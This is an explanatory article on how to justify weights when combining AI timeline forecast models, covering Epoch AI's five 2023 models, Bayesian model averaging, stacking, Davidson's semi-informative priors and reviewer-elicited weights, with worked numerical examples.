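# How to justify weights on competing AI timeline models that have no track record

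## What does a weight on an AI timeline model mean?

An AI timeline model turns stated assumptions into a probability distribution over the arrival date, which is the date when AI reaches some milestone. The milestone is often transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some models use a related milestone such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do almost everything a person can. There is no settled theory of how AI progress leads to these milestones, so modellers base their models on very different things, such as the price of computing power, the number of past scientific breakthroughs or the historical growth of the world economy.

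People build these models because there are too many relevant considerations to weigh in one's head. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that a model makes the weighing explicit, so readers can see which trends and arguments drive the forecast and can substitute other numbers. It also warns that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Other teams make different guesses and choose different model structures, so their predicted arrival dates differ by decades, sometimes centuries.

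Someone who has to plan around AI usually wants one set of probabilities. Picking a favourite model and ignoring the others is one way to get it, but that amounts to certainty about which model to trust. The usual alternative is a weighted mixture:

p(t) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(t)

Here pₖ(t) is the probability of arrival by year t under model k, and wₖ is that model's weight. The weights are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The only difficult step is explaining where the weights come from, since the arithmetic is trivial.

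### Five models from 2023

In 2023, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a review of timeline forecasts that included five explicit models. The review summarised the models as follows.

| Model | Arrival by 2030 | Arrival by 2050 | Arrival by 2100 | Median arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
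| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system from computation in nature, such as the amount a human brain performs over a lifetime or the amount evolution performed in producing the brain. The estimates range from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. Cotra assigns each a weight, so the model is itself a mixture. It then projects when a developer could afford that much computation, given better algorithms, cheaper hardware and a growing willingness to spend.

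Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors use almost no detail about how AI works. They treat AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far, and generalise Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n straight failures. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a one-half chance, which is far too high for AI, so Davidson starts lower. The resulting probability depends on that starting value, on whether a trial is a calendar year or a year of one researcher's work, and on when the count begins. The natural choice is 1956, when the field is usually said to have begun.

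The insights-based model starts from a guess at the share of necessary discoveries that researchers have already made, and assumes that the rest will come at the steady rate observed since 1945. The whole brain emulation model estimates when software will be able to simulate an entire human brain. It draws separate dates for sufficient hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience, and takes the latest. The phase transitions model builds on economist Robin Hanson's work on past shifts to much faster modes of economic production. It estimates how many times the economy usually doubles between shifts, and also assumes that AI will cause the next one.

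The mixture's probability of arrival by 2050 depends heavily on the weight given to biological anchors. It is 47% with all the weight on that model, 30% with half the weight on it and the rest split evenly among the other four, and 13% with none on it. Moving a tenth of the weight from phase transitions to biological anchors adds about 4 percentage points to the 2050 figure but only half a point to the 2030 figure, because the models' probabilities for 2030 are close. Whole brain emulation has the lowest probability of the five for 2030 and the highest for 2100, so giving it more weight lowers the mixture's 2030 probability and raises its 2100 probability.

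The five models have slightly different targets. Whole brain emulation could transform the economy, but AI could do so without it, and economic growth could shift without AI. A mixture of the models treats these targets as one event with one date, which is a simplification whatever the weights. Epoch AI also had to interpolate some of the probabilities by fitting curves to the few points that the original works gave.

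### The forecasts have moved

The table is a historical record. Leading forecasts now give much earlier dates, partly because the inputs grew faster than the modellers had assumed. A later model by Davidson, which also counts AI's own contribution to AI research, put AGI at 2040 when it came out. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. The biological anchors estimate has also moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that with updated trend data, compute-based models of this kind give central estimates around 2030.

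The most closely watched current case is the AI Futures Model, which its makers released in December 2025 and have revised through 2026. Its main early milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version relied on time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The modellers extrapolate time horizon against effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. They guess which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, then simulate how soon effective compute will reach the level needed for it, allowing for slower growth in computing power and for AI speeding up the research.

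The dates have moved quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, the medians in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) were January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Brendan Halstead. The spread around those medians differed greatly, with Kokotajlo's 90th percentile at April 2030 and Lifland's at October 2070. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a stronger milestone, an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete, would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially.

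METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses 8 parameters in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR objects that the larger model depends too heavily on time horizon, because a single parameter, for how much harder or easier each doubling becomes, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

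So the weighting problem has persisted beyond the 2023 numbers, and it now also arises within a single model. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began estimating the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder in three ways: from time horizon, from AI companies' revenue, and from coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers). Each forecaster assigned weights to the three methods, and the model combines the results as a weighted mixture.

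### Three meanings of the same number

The formula doesn't specify what wₖ means. It can mean at least three different things, and evidence that supports a weight of 0.5 in one sense may be irrelevant in another.

Epoch AI treated a weight as the probability that a model's assumptions are essentially right, and averaged its staff's estimates of that probability. The mixture is then an ordinary probability calculation, which multiplies the chance that each model's assumptions hold by the chance of arrival by year t if they do, and adds up the results. Justifying a weight in this sense takes evidence about the model's assumptions. For biological anchors, that means evidence on whether a shortage of training computation is what separates present systems from transformative ones, and on how fast such computation gets cheaper.

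The decomposition works only if exactly one model's assumptions are right, and the five models do not meet that condition. Suppose someone gives biological anchors a 30% chance of being right and semi-informative priors 10%, and thinks it 60% likely that all five models are wrong. To make the weights sum to 1, this person has to rescale them to 0.75 and 0.25. The mixture then gives a 38% chance of arrival by 2050, but only on the condition that one of the two models is right. Without the rescaling, the two models contribute only 15 percentage points. The models don't cover the case where all five are wrong, so the overall probability could be anywhere between 15% and 75%.

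Two models can also both be right. If biological anchors is correct about machine learning and the emulation model is correct about brains, there are two routes to transformative AI, and it will arrive by whichever opens first. If the routes were independent, the chance of arrival by 2050 would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%, whereas a mixture with half the weight on each model gives 36%. Epoch AI doubts that the routes are independent, since early success by one would weaken the incentive to pursue the other, but even so, the mixture doesn't measure the chance that at least one route succeeds by 2050. Semi-informative priors also fit the scheme badly, because they state what to expect when one knows very little, and it is hard to say what would make such a statement true or false.

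A weight can instead express how reliable a method is, without implying that its assumptions are true. For example, the AI Futures Project gives some weight to extrapolating AI revenue. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had revenue of roughly $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project concedes that there is something silly about this, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. The weight would be hard to defend as the probability that the growth will continue, but it makes sense as a judgement that the method carries some information about AI timelines.

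Arguments that a method is reliable also look different. In August, the AI Futures Project gave coding uplift the most weight because the level of uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder is clearer than the corresponding time horizon or revenue, and because the uplift trend looks closer to a plain exponential. Time horizon was easier to measure. METR's complaint about the parameter that shifts the date by 21 years is also about reliability, because a method whose output depends that much on one guess deserves less trust, whether or not the guess is right. The best evidence of reliability would be each method's past performance on similar questions.

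The remaining meaning is purely practical. A forecaster can choose whatever weights make the combination most accurate on past cases. With a set of past events i, where yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and pₖᵢ is the probability that model k gave to event i, the forecaster picks the weights that make

Σᵢ (Σₖ wₖ pₖᵢ − yᵢ)²

as small as possible. Such a weight carries no opinion about any model taken alone. If events of some kind happen 40% of the time, and one model always gives them 50% while another always gives them 30%, equal weights correct the bias of both, though neither model is right. A good model can get a weight near zero because it repeats the errors of a slightly better one. What justifies these weights is a record of past errors, long enough to show which models err in the same direction at the same time. Arguments about plausibility cannot stand in for it.

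In practice, people switch between these meanings. Epoch AI describes its weights both as credence in a model's assumptions and as a rough picture of "relative trustworthiness", and these can give different numbers. If someone defends a weight by showing that a trend is well measured, they have argued that the method is reliable, but not that the trend will continue.

### Why there is no track record

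A track record is a set of past forecasts about clearly defined events whose outcomes are now known. With enough of these forecasts, one can check calibration, for example whether events given a 20% chance happened about a fifth of the time. Weather forecasters collect this evidence every day. Error-minimising weights require it, and it would settle many arguments about reliability.

There is almost no evidence for checking predicted arrival dates, because transformative AI can arrive for the first time only once and has not yet arrived. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about AGI, and they rate specific date predictions as a weak signal because these have no track record and shift so much with their parameters. We also learn little from the fact that transformative AI has not arrived yet, since all five of Epoch AI's models gave at least a 92% chance that it would not arrive by 2030.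 Even if it did arrive, each model would have a record of only one case.

The dates of some older forecasts have passed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, based on an estimate of how many operations per second the brain performs. He was wrong, and later moved the date to 2040. Still, the AI Futures Project thinks that forecasting from the brain's computation has a surprisingly good record, because Moravec and others who used it early came closer than most of their contemporaries probably would have. That comparison relies on a guess about what those contemporaries would have said. Moravec's forecast was also a single date, and a model that spreads its probability over a century can almost never be proved wrong so clearly. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has since 2001 given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028,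 and neither outcome would show that Legg was badly calibrated.

The larger collections of old predictions are not much help in weighting models. Most historical predictions about AI timelines were informal and had vague targets. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 such predictions in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. That is a reason to distrust expert hunches, but it does not help in choosing between biological anchors and semi-informative priors.

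People can grade near-term predictions about things like benchmark scores, computing power or revenue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that almost everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress. The AI Futures Model has had a similar test. Even its most aggressive version, from August 2026, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November, the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues then inferred from METR's estimates. More results like these come in every few months, but they don't test forecasts of arrival dates. Sarma and colleagues caution that a forecaster can be well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores but poorly calibrated on when AGI will arrive.

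## Why can Bayesian model averaging not supply the weights?

Bayesian model averaging is the standard way to weight rival models. It starts with a probability that each model is right, then raises or lowers that probability according to how well the model predicted observed data. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) recommend it in *Bayesian model averaging* because analysts tend to pick one model and treat it as if it had generated the data, which makes them overconfident. Averaging accounts for the uncertainty about which model is right, and in their examples it also improved predictions of new cases.

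Those examples had many outcomes to learn from, whereas timeline models have none of this kind. One example used the records of several hundred cirrhosis patients and tested the predictions on 152 of them. In a comment printed with the tutorial, David Draper found the gain modest even with these data. Of the patients whom averaging put in the high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 75% and 72% for two ways of picking a single model, and each figure had a standard error of 5 or 6 points.

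### How the method works

Let wₖ be the probability, before anyone looks at the data y, that model k is right, and let Lₖ be the probability that model k gave to y. The probability that model k is right and y occurs is then wₖLₖ. Adding this up over all the models gives the total probability of y. Once y has occurred, the new weight of model k is its share of that total:

wₖ′ = wₖLₖ / Σⱼ wⱼLⱼ

Lₖ is the marginal likelihood. Most models have parameters θ whose values are uncertain, so Lₖ is an average over the modeller's own distribution for them:

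Lₖ = ∫ p(y | θ, Mₖ) p(θ | Mₖ) dθ

With two models, the ratio of the new weights is the ratio of the old weights times the Bayes factor, L₁/L₂. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, not their absolute size, so if both models gave the data a probability of 0.001, their weights stay the same. Raising one model's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 takes a Bayes factor of 9 in its favor.

The formula requires every model to assign a probability to the same data. It also requires a starting weight for every model, but provides no way to choose those weights.

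### Updating on non-arrival

The five models from 2023 do all give a probability for one event, the arrival of transformative AI by 2030. If 2030 passes without it, each model's likelihood is one minus that probability, so biological anchors gets 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. The table applies the formula to equal starting weights and to the average weights that Epoch AI's staff gave the models.

| Model | Likelihood of no arrival by 2030 | Equal weights (0.20) after no arrival | Staff weights | Staff weights after no arrival | Staff weights after arrival |
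|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.92 | 0.192 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.94 | 0.197 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Insights-based model | 0.96 | 0.201 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.99 | 0.207 | 0.03 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
| Phase transitions | 0.97 | 0.203 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Non-arrival hardly changes the weights. Weights that start equal end up between 0.192 and 0.207, and a weight of 0.50 on biological anchors, the model with the highest chance of arrival by 2030, falls to 0.49. Even if there were no arrival until 2050, biological anchors would still have a weight of 0.37.

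The combined forecast changes more than the weights do. With the staff weights, the mixture gives a 29% chance of arrival by 2050, which falls to 24% if 2030 passes without arrival. Nearly all of that drop comes from removing the years before 2030 from each model's distribution, and the new weights account for only about 0.3 percentage points.

Arrival by 2030 would be stronger evidence, because the models' probabilities for it range from 1% to 8%. It would raise the weight on biological anchors from 0.50 to 0.63, but too late to help forecast the arrival date.

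Non-arrival will distinguish better between some of the recent forecasts. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast gives a probability of about 0.10 that April 2030 will pass without an Automated Coder, and Lifland's gives almost 0.50. If that happens, the Bayes factor would be nearly 5 in favor of Lifland's forecast, which would move equal weights to about 0.83 for Lifland's and 0.17 for Kokotajlo's. But the two forecasts use different settings of the same model and concern the same milestone, and the evidence would come after the years that people most want to plan for.

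### The models do not forecast the same data

Updating the weights sooner requires other observations, such as the price of computing power, but the models make predictions about different things. Biological anchors includes projections of hardware prices, whereas the version of semi-informative priors that treats each calendar year as a trial gives only a probability of arrival.

Suppose biological anchors gave a probability of 0.3 to the range in which hardware prices ended up, which would be a good forecast if there were ten equally wide ranges. Semi-informative priors gave no probability for hardware prices. If we count the missing forecast as a likelihood of 1, the weight of biological anchors relative to semi-informative priors falls by 70%, only because Cotra made a forecast and Davidson didn't. If we leave the observation out, the weights don't change.

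If we asked Davidson what he would have expected of hardware prices and used his answer, the weights would depend partly on a guess that isn't in the model. Near-term observations can give a proper Bayes factor between two models only if both models forecast them.

Non-arrival is a shared observation only if the models forecast the same event, and these five don't. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) forecasts AGI, which could exist by 2030 without anyone having emulated a brain and without the world economy having shifted to a much faster mode of growth. In that case, the semi-informative priors model would get a likelihood of 0.06. Biological anchors would get 0.08 and the insights-based model 0.04, if we accept that their targets had been reached too. The emulation and phase transitions models would get 0.99 and 0.97, because the events they forecast wouldn't have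 happened.

Starting from the staff weights, the formula would raise the weight on phase transitions from 0.16 to 0.64 and cut the weight on biological anchors from 0.50 to 0.16. Phase transitions would gain the most from AI's early arrival, even though it made AI look more remote than any other model except the emulation model. The arithmetic is correct, but it compares probabilities of different events.

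### Data that the modellers had already seen

A marginal likelihood should measure prediction, so the modeller has to choose the prior p(θ | Mₖ) without using the data y. Suppose a model has a single parameter, the yearly chance of a major discovery, and that eight of the last ten years had one. A modeller who treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely before seeing the data gets a marginal likelihood of about 0.0020 for that exact sequence of years. A modeller who looks at the data first and sets the chance to 0.8 gets about 0.0067. Looking first more than triples the model's Bayes factor against any rival, although the second modeller hasn't predicted anything.

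The timeline models rely heavily on the historical record, such as past discoveries and economic growth, so we can't give them credit for matching the same history again. A hindcast, which tests a model on data from before it was built, has this problem whenever the modeller knew the data.

All the modellers also knew that transformative AI hadn't arrived yet. Nobody would have published a model that implied arrival by 1990, so the decades without it give little evidence for favouring one model over another.

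Starting weights can have the same flaw. Epoch AI says its staff gave the emulation model little weight (0.03), partly because the model's projections of computing power had turned out wrong. Anyone who starts from that weight and then lowers it because of those projections counts the same error twice.

### Wide guesses about parameters

The marginal likelihood also depends on how widely a modeller spreads the parameters, even where the spread makes no difference to the model's conclusions. Suppose model A holds that some growth rate has not changed. Model B holds that it has changed by an unknown amount, and gives that amount a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation τ. The measured change is 3, with a standard error of 1. The Bayes factor in favour of B is

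(1 + τ²)^(−1/2) × exp[4.5 τ² / (1 + τ²)]

and the table shows it for four values of τ.

| τ | B's estimate of the change | Bayes factor for B | B's weight, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.70 | 18 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 8.6 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

B's estimate is practically the same in the last three rows, yet its weight falls from 0.90 to 0.08. Most people would take a measurement three standard errors from zero as good evidence of a change. The weight falls because a very wide distribution puts most of its probability on changes of tens or hundreds, which did not occur, and leaves little for values near 3. As τ goes to infinity, the Bayes factor goes to zero whatever the measurement is, a result that *The Bayesian Way* (2025) presents as Bartlett's paradox. According to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High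 Energy Physics* (2013), Dennis Lindley described the underlying problem in 1957 and Maurice Bartlett made a crucial correction the same year.

We often can't tell whether a standard deviation is absurd for the parameters of a timeline model, though we can usually tell that one of 1,000 is absurd for a familiar quantity. Cotra's estimates of the computation needed for a transformative system span 28 orders of magnitude, and a reasonable person could defend a range several orders narrower or wider.

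A wider range can also raise a model's likelihood, depending on the data. In one variant in Davidson's report, the required computation is equally likely to lie anywhere within a range of 20 orders of magnitude. Developers had already covered 2.7 of them without success, so the variant gave non-arrival a probability of 1 − 2.7/20, or 0.865. Extending the range upwards to 40 orders of magnitude would raise that likelihood to 0.93. A modeller who chose the wider range simply to be cautious would therefore increase the model's weight, as if it had made a better prediction.

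### When every model is wrong

The statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith call a set of models M-closed if one of them is true. Enough data will then drive that model's weight towards 1. A set is M-open if analysts know that none of its models is true and can't write down the one that is. Timeline models are M-open, since nobody thinks any of them fully describes how AI will develop.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) explain in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that, as data accumulate, Bayesian model averaging puts all the weight on the single model closest to the truth. The closest model is the one whose average log probability on the data falls least short of the true process's. That model may still be a bad one. It is also the closest only for the kind of data used to compute the weights, which for timeline models would not be arrival dates.

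With a limited amount of data, the method may not even find the closest model. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this because biologists who used the method to reconstruct evolutionary trees kept getting near-certain support for trees that contradicted each other. Their simplest example is a fair coin. One model gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6, so they are equally wrong. After x heads in n tosses, the odds in favour of the 0.4 model, from equal starting weights, are

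(0.4/0.6)^(2x − n)

An excess of 12 heads over tails is enough to give the 0.6 model more than 99% of the weight, whether the coin has been tossed 100 times or a million. Excesses this large are very common in long runs. One of the two models has more than 99% of the weight in about 73% of cases after 1,000 tosses and in 99% after a million, and chance determines which model it is.

Making one model better doesn't fix this quickly. If the models give heads 0.42 and 0.60, the first is less wrong and will eventually get nearly all the weight. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse model still has more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of cases, and the chance of this stays above 1% until after more than 11,000 tosses. Yang and Zhu conclude that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The problem disappears when both models err in the same direction, for example with 0.40 and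 0.42. Timeline models with medians from the late 2020s to after 2100 probably err in both directions.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same behaviour in published research. One case was a well-known comparison of nine versions of a macroeconomic model, which had given one version a probability of 0.99. They drew 1,000 new data sets by resampling blocks of the original data and repeated the comparison on each. Only 35% of the repeats gave any version a probability above 0.99, and which version that was varied among five of the nine.

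Oelrich and colleagues' mathematical analysis, which covers linear regression, links such instability to models that approximate the data in very different ways and to flexible models with few parameters in common. The instability gets worse when the models understate how variable the data are. Timeline models fit the first two conditions well. Oelrich and colleagues also warn that model probabilities are very likely to be overconfident when researchers cover a wide space of possibilities with a handful of models, which is a fair description of Epoch AI's five models.

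More data can even make the weights worse. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) ran simulations in which the models wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. As the sample grew, the weight moved to worse and worse models with more and more parameters.

When non-arrival is the only evidence, the weights on timeline models barely move, so this overconfidence doesn't arise. It could arise if someone added a long series of benchmark scores. Suppose each of 50 scores favours one model by a Bayes factor of only 1.2. If the scores are independent, the combined Bayes factor is about 9,100. If they all reflect one underlying trend, the real evidence could be closer to a single factor of 1.2, but the formula would still give about 9,100 unless the models account for how the scores are related.

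### Stacking

Statisticians have a method designed for the case where every model is wrong. Stacking ignores the question of which model is true and looks for the weights that would have predicted best. In the version that Yao and colleagues recommend, these are the weights that maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

where y₋ᵢ stands for all the observations except yᵢ. Each model has to predict an observation that it hasn't used, and the weights that give the best average log score win. Like weights that minimise squared error on past forecasts, they carry no opinion about whether any one model is true.

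There is good reason to prefer stacking to Bayesian model averaging when there are enough data. Gelman (2024), discussing work by Oelrich and colleagues in the blog post *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, writes that stacking and similar methods seem to work much better than Bayesian model averaging for a discrete set of models. A reader asked why anyone would want the probability that a model is correct when all the models are known to be wrong, and Gelman agreed that he is almost never interested in that probability.

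But stacking needs observed outcomes of the kind that the models forecast, and for arrival dates there are none. A single outcome would produce unreasonable weights, because stacking would put all the weight on whichever model gave that outcome the highest probability. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2030, the emulation model would get all the weight, since it gave non-arrival a probability of 99%. If it has arrived, biological anchors would get all the weight, even though it gave arrival a probability of only 8%.

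A few dozen outcomes would help, though weights fitted to short records often do worse than a simple average. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) proves that stacking approaches the best Bayesian choice as data accumulate when the true model is outside the set but analysts can still reason about it. The proof doesn't carry over to the M-open case, so the theoretical argument for stacking is also incomplete here.

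### Updating within one family of models

Bayesian updating works in one part of the timeline literature, Davidson's semi-informative priors. These are a family of rules that differ in settings such as the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success a rule gives the first trial. Davidson puts a starting weight on each rule, then updates the weights using the fact that nobody had developed AGI by 2020. Because he was weighting rules within one family, he never had to choose between biological anchors and economic history.

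For one common setting, the likelihoods are easy to derive. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). The probability that the first n trials all fail is therefore

(1 − 1/N) × (1 − 1/(N + 1)) × … × (1 − 1/(N + n − 1)) = (N − 1)/(N + n − 1)

With one trial a year from 1956, there were 64 failures by 2020. A rule that starts at 1/1,000 gave that record a probability of 999/1,063, or 0.94. A rule that starts at 1/100 gave it 0.61, and one that starts at 1/10 gave it 0.12. Putting these into the formula for the weights reproduces Davidson's results:

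| Rules, with equal starting weights | Weights in 2020 | AGI by 2036, weights not updated | AGI by 2036, weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 and 1/1,000 | 39%, 61% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 1/10 and 1/100 | 17%, 83% | 13% | 10% |
| 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 | 7.4%, 36%, 56% | 9.5% | 5.4% |

Davidson does the same for the possibility that AGI can't be built, treating it as a rule that gave non-arrival a probability of 1. If this rule starts with 20% of the weight, by 2020 it has 23% if the rival rule starts at 1/300, and 67% if the rival starts at 1/10.

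The update works because it mostly avoids the obstacles to comparing unrelated models. Every rule assigns a probability to the same 64 years and uses the same definition of AGI. The likelihoods also range from 0.12 to 0.94, whereas those of Epoch AI's five models range only from 0.92 to 0.99. Because the rules in the table differ only in one number, choosing among them is much like estimating a parameter. Gelman is usually happy with ordinary Bayesian methods for continuous parameters, and Oelrich and colleagues expect less overconfidence when models share much of their structure. The framework as a whole may still be wrong, in which case the update only finds the better rules within it.

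Davidson also guards against using the data twice. He tells readers not to give a rule a low starting weight just because it made early arrival likely, since the update will lower its weight for that anyway. But his case for first-trial probabilities below 1/20 relies partly on the 64 years of failure, because one of his reasons is that higher probabilities lead to an implausibly large update towards AGI being impossible.

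The update mainly lowers the weights of rules that few people would have favored. Within Davidson's preferred range for the first-trial probability, from 1/1,000 to 1/100, it changes the forecast for 2036 by less than a percentage point. In his most conservative scenario, the likelihoods are 0.94, 0.90 and 1, so starting weights of 50%, 30% and 20% become 50%, 29% and 21%. A later starting date also removes much of the evidence. If serious efforts to build AGI began in 2000 rather than 1956, the probability of no AGI by 2020 under the rule that starts at 1/100 is 0.83 instead of 0.61.

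Other approaches can join the family if they are translated into rules of the same kind. Davidson turns some of the biological anchors into rules in which a trial is an increase in the computation used to develop AI, then updates them along with the other rules. The resulting weights apply to the translated rules, not to Cotra's model, which has its own distribution over how much computation is needed.

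Davidson's central estimate starts with 30% of the weight on rules that count calendar years, 30% on rules that count researchers' years of work, 30% on rules that count computation, and 10% on AGI being impossible. After the update, it gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs and starting weights he finds plausible give chances from 1% to 18%. He says he set the starting weights by intuition.

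## Can reviewers' judgement of plausibility justify the weights?

Weights usually come from intuition like Davidson's. Someone who knows the models compares their assumptions and chooses weights, which is always possible because it doesn't require knowing any outcomes. But the weights are trustworthy only if reviewers can tell good models from bad ones before the arrival date, and if other competent reviewers would have chosen roughly the same weights.

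### Eight reviewers at Epoch AI

The staff weights used above come from 2023, when Epoch AI asked eight staff members how likely each model's assumptions and methodology were to be "essentially accurate". It rescaled each person's answers to sum to 1, then averaged them across the eight people. The last two columns of the table show what each person's weights imply when multiplied by the models' own probabilities.

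| Reviewer | Biological anchors | Semi-informative priors | Other three models | Arrival by 2050 | Arrival by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 38% | 65% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 26% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 41% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 25% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 16% | 33% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 35% | 62% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 28% | 49% |
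| 8 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 28% | 49% |
| Published average | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 29% | 51% |

The 0.22 in the last row is 0.16 for phase transitions plus 0.03 each for the insights-based and emulation models. The averages in that row differ slightly from the plain means of the eight rows (0.52 for biological anchors and 0.14 for phase transitions), but this changes the 2050 figure by less than a percentage point.

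All eight reviewers gave most of their weight to biological anchors and semi-informative priors combined, and none gave the emulation model more than 0.07. In its written comments, Epoch AI says that current AI progress has little to do with emulating brains, but it doesn't explain why phase transitions got five times the weight of the insights-based model.

The reviewers disagreed mostly about how to divide the weight between the top two models. Epoch AI attributes this to whether a reviewer preferred an inside view, which uses detailed evidence about computing power and algorithms, or an outside view, which uses broad historical base rates. The weight on biological anchors ranged from 0.14 to 0.83, and the implied chance of arrival by 2050 ranged from 16% to 41%. The median arrival date falls after 2100 for five of the eight reviewers, though only slightly after for two of those five.

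Averaging the weights gives the same mixture as averaging the eight reviewers' separate mixtures. Leaving out any one reviewer keeps the 2050 figure between 28% and 32%, but this stability only shows that one person's opinion has limited influence on an average of eight. We can't tell from it whether 16% or 41% is the better forecast, and the published average hides how far apart the reviewers were.

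Epoch AI's combined figure for 2050 was 27%, while weighting the table directly gives 29%. Epoch AI got its figure by fitting a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to the known points of each forecast and then combining the curves. For 2030, its published figure was 8%, while direct weighting gives 6%. The eight reviewers' individual weights give between 5% and 7%, so for that year the choice of curve mattered about as much as the choice of reviewer.

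The same staff also weighted five forecasts made without an explicit model, this time by how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated. They gave 0.40 to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters selected for strong past performance, and 0.23 to the forecasting platform Metaculus. The combined forecast gave a 57% chance of arrival by 2050, about twice the figure from the models. Epoch AI infers that people's overall forecasts draw on a lot of information missing from all the models. So its weights on the models were not meant to produce the staff's own overall forecasts.

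### Weights inside a single model

Modellers also use judgement to weight the components of their own models. Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors gave 5% to the computation in a human lifetime, 10% to the computation in evolution, and 10% to an anchor based on the size of the human genome. It gave 65% to training a network about as large as the brain, with 20% for short tasks, 30% for medium tasks and 15% for long tasks. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these was right.

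Critics spent a lot of effort on the stranger anchors, but dropping every anchor except the central one barely changes the model's estimates, as Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). This medium-task anchor assumes a brain-sized network with tasks of hours to days. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel because Cotra gave 25% of the weight to the lifetime and short-task anchors together and another 25% to the long-task and evolution anchors, which left the middle of the distribution close to the medium-task anchor. The extreme anchors matter more for the tails, including the chance of very early arrival.

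The growth rate mattered much more than the anchors. Suppose a transformative system needs 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the best system of 2020, and effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, roughly the rate Cotra expected. Closing the gap takes 12/log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years. Raising or lowering the requirement by a factor of ten changes the time by less than two years. Cotra assumed that better algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3 to the yearly growth. If they contributed a factor of 2 instead, the gap would close in about 16 years.

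Cotra's 2020 estimate of algorithmic progress later proved far too low, and a careful reader could have found its weakness at the time. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, and her estimate came mostly from one study of six image-recognition models. According to Alexander, a critic who writes as nostalgebraist noticed this at the time, but mentioned it only as an aside to a different argument.

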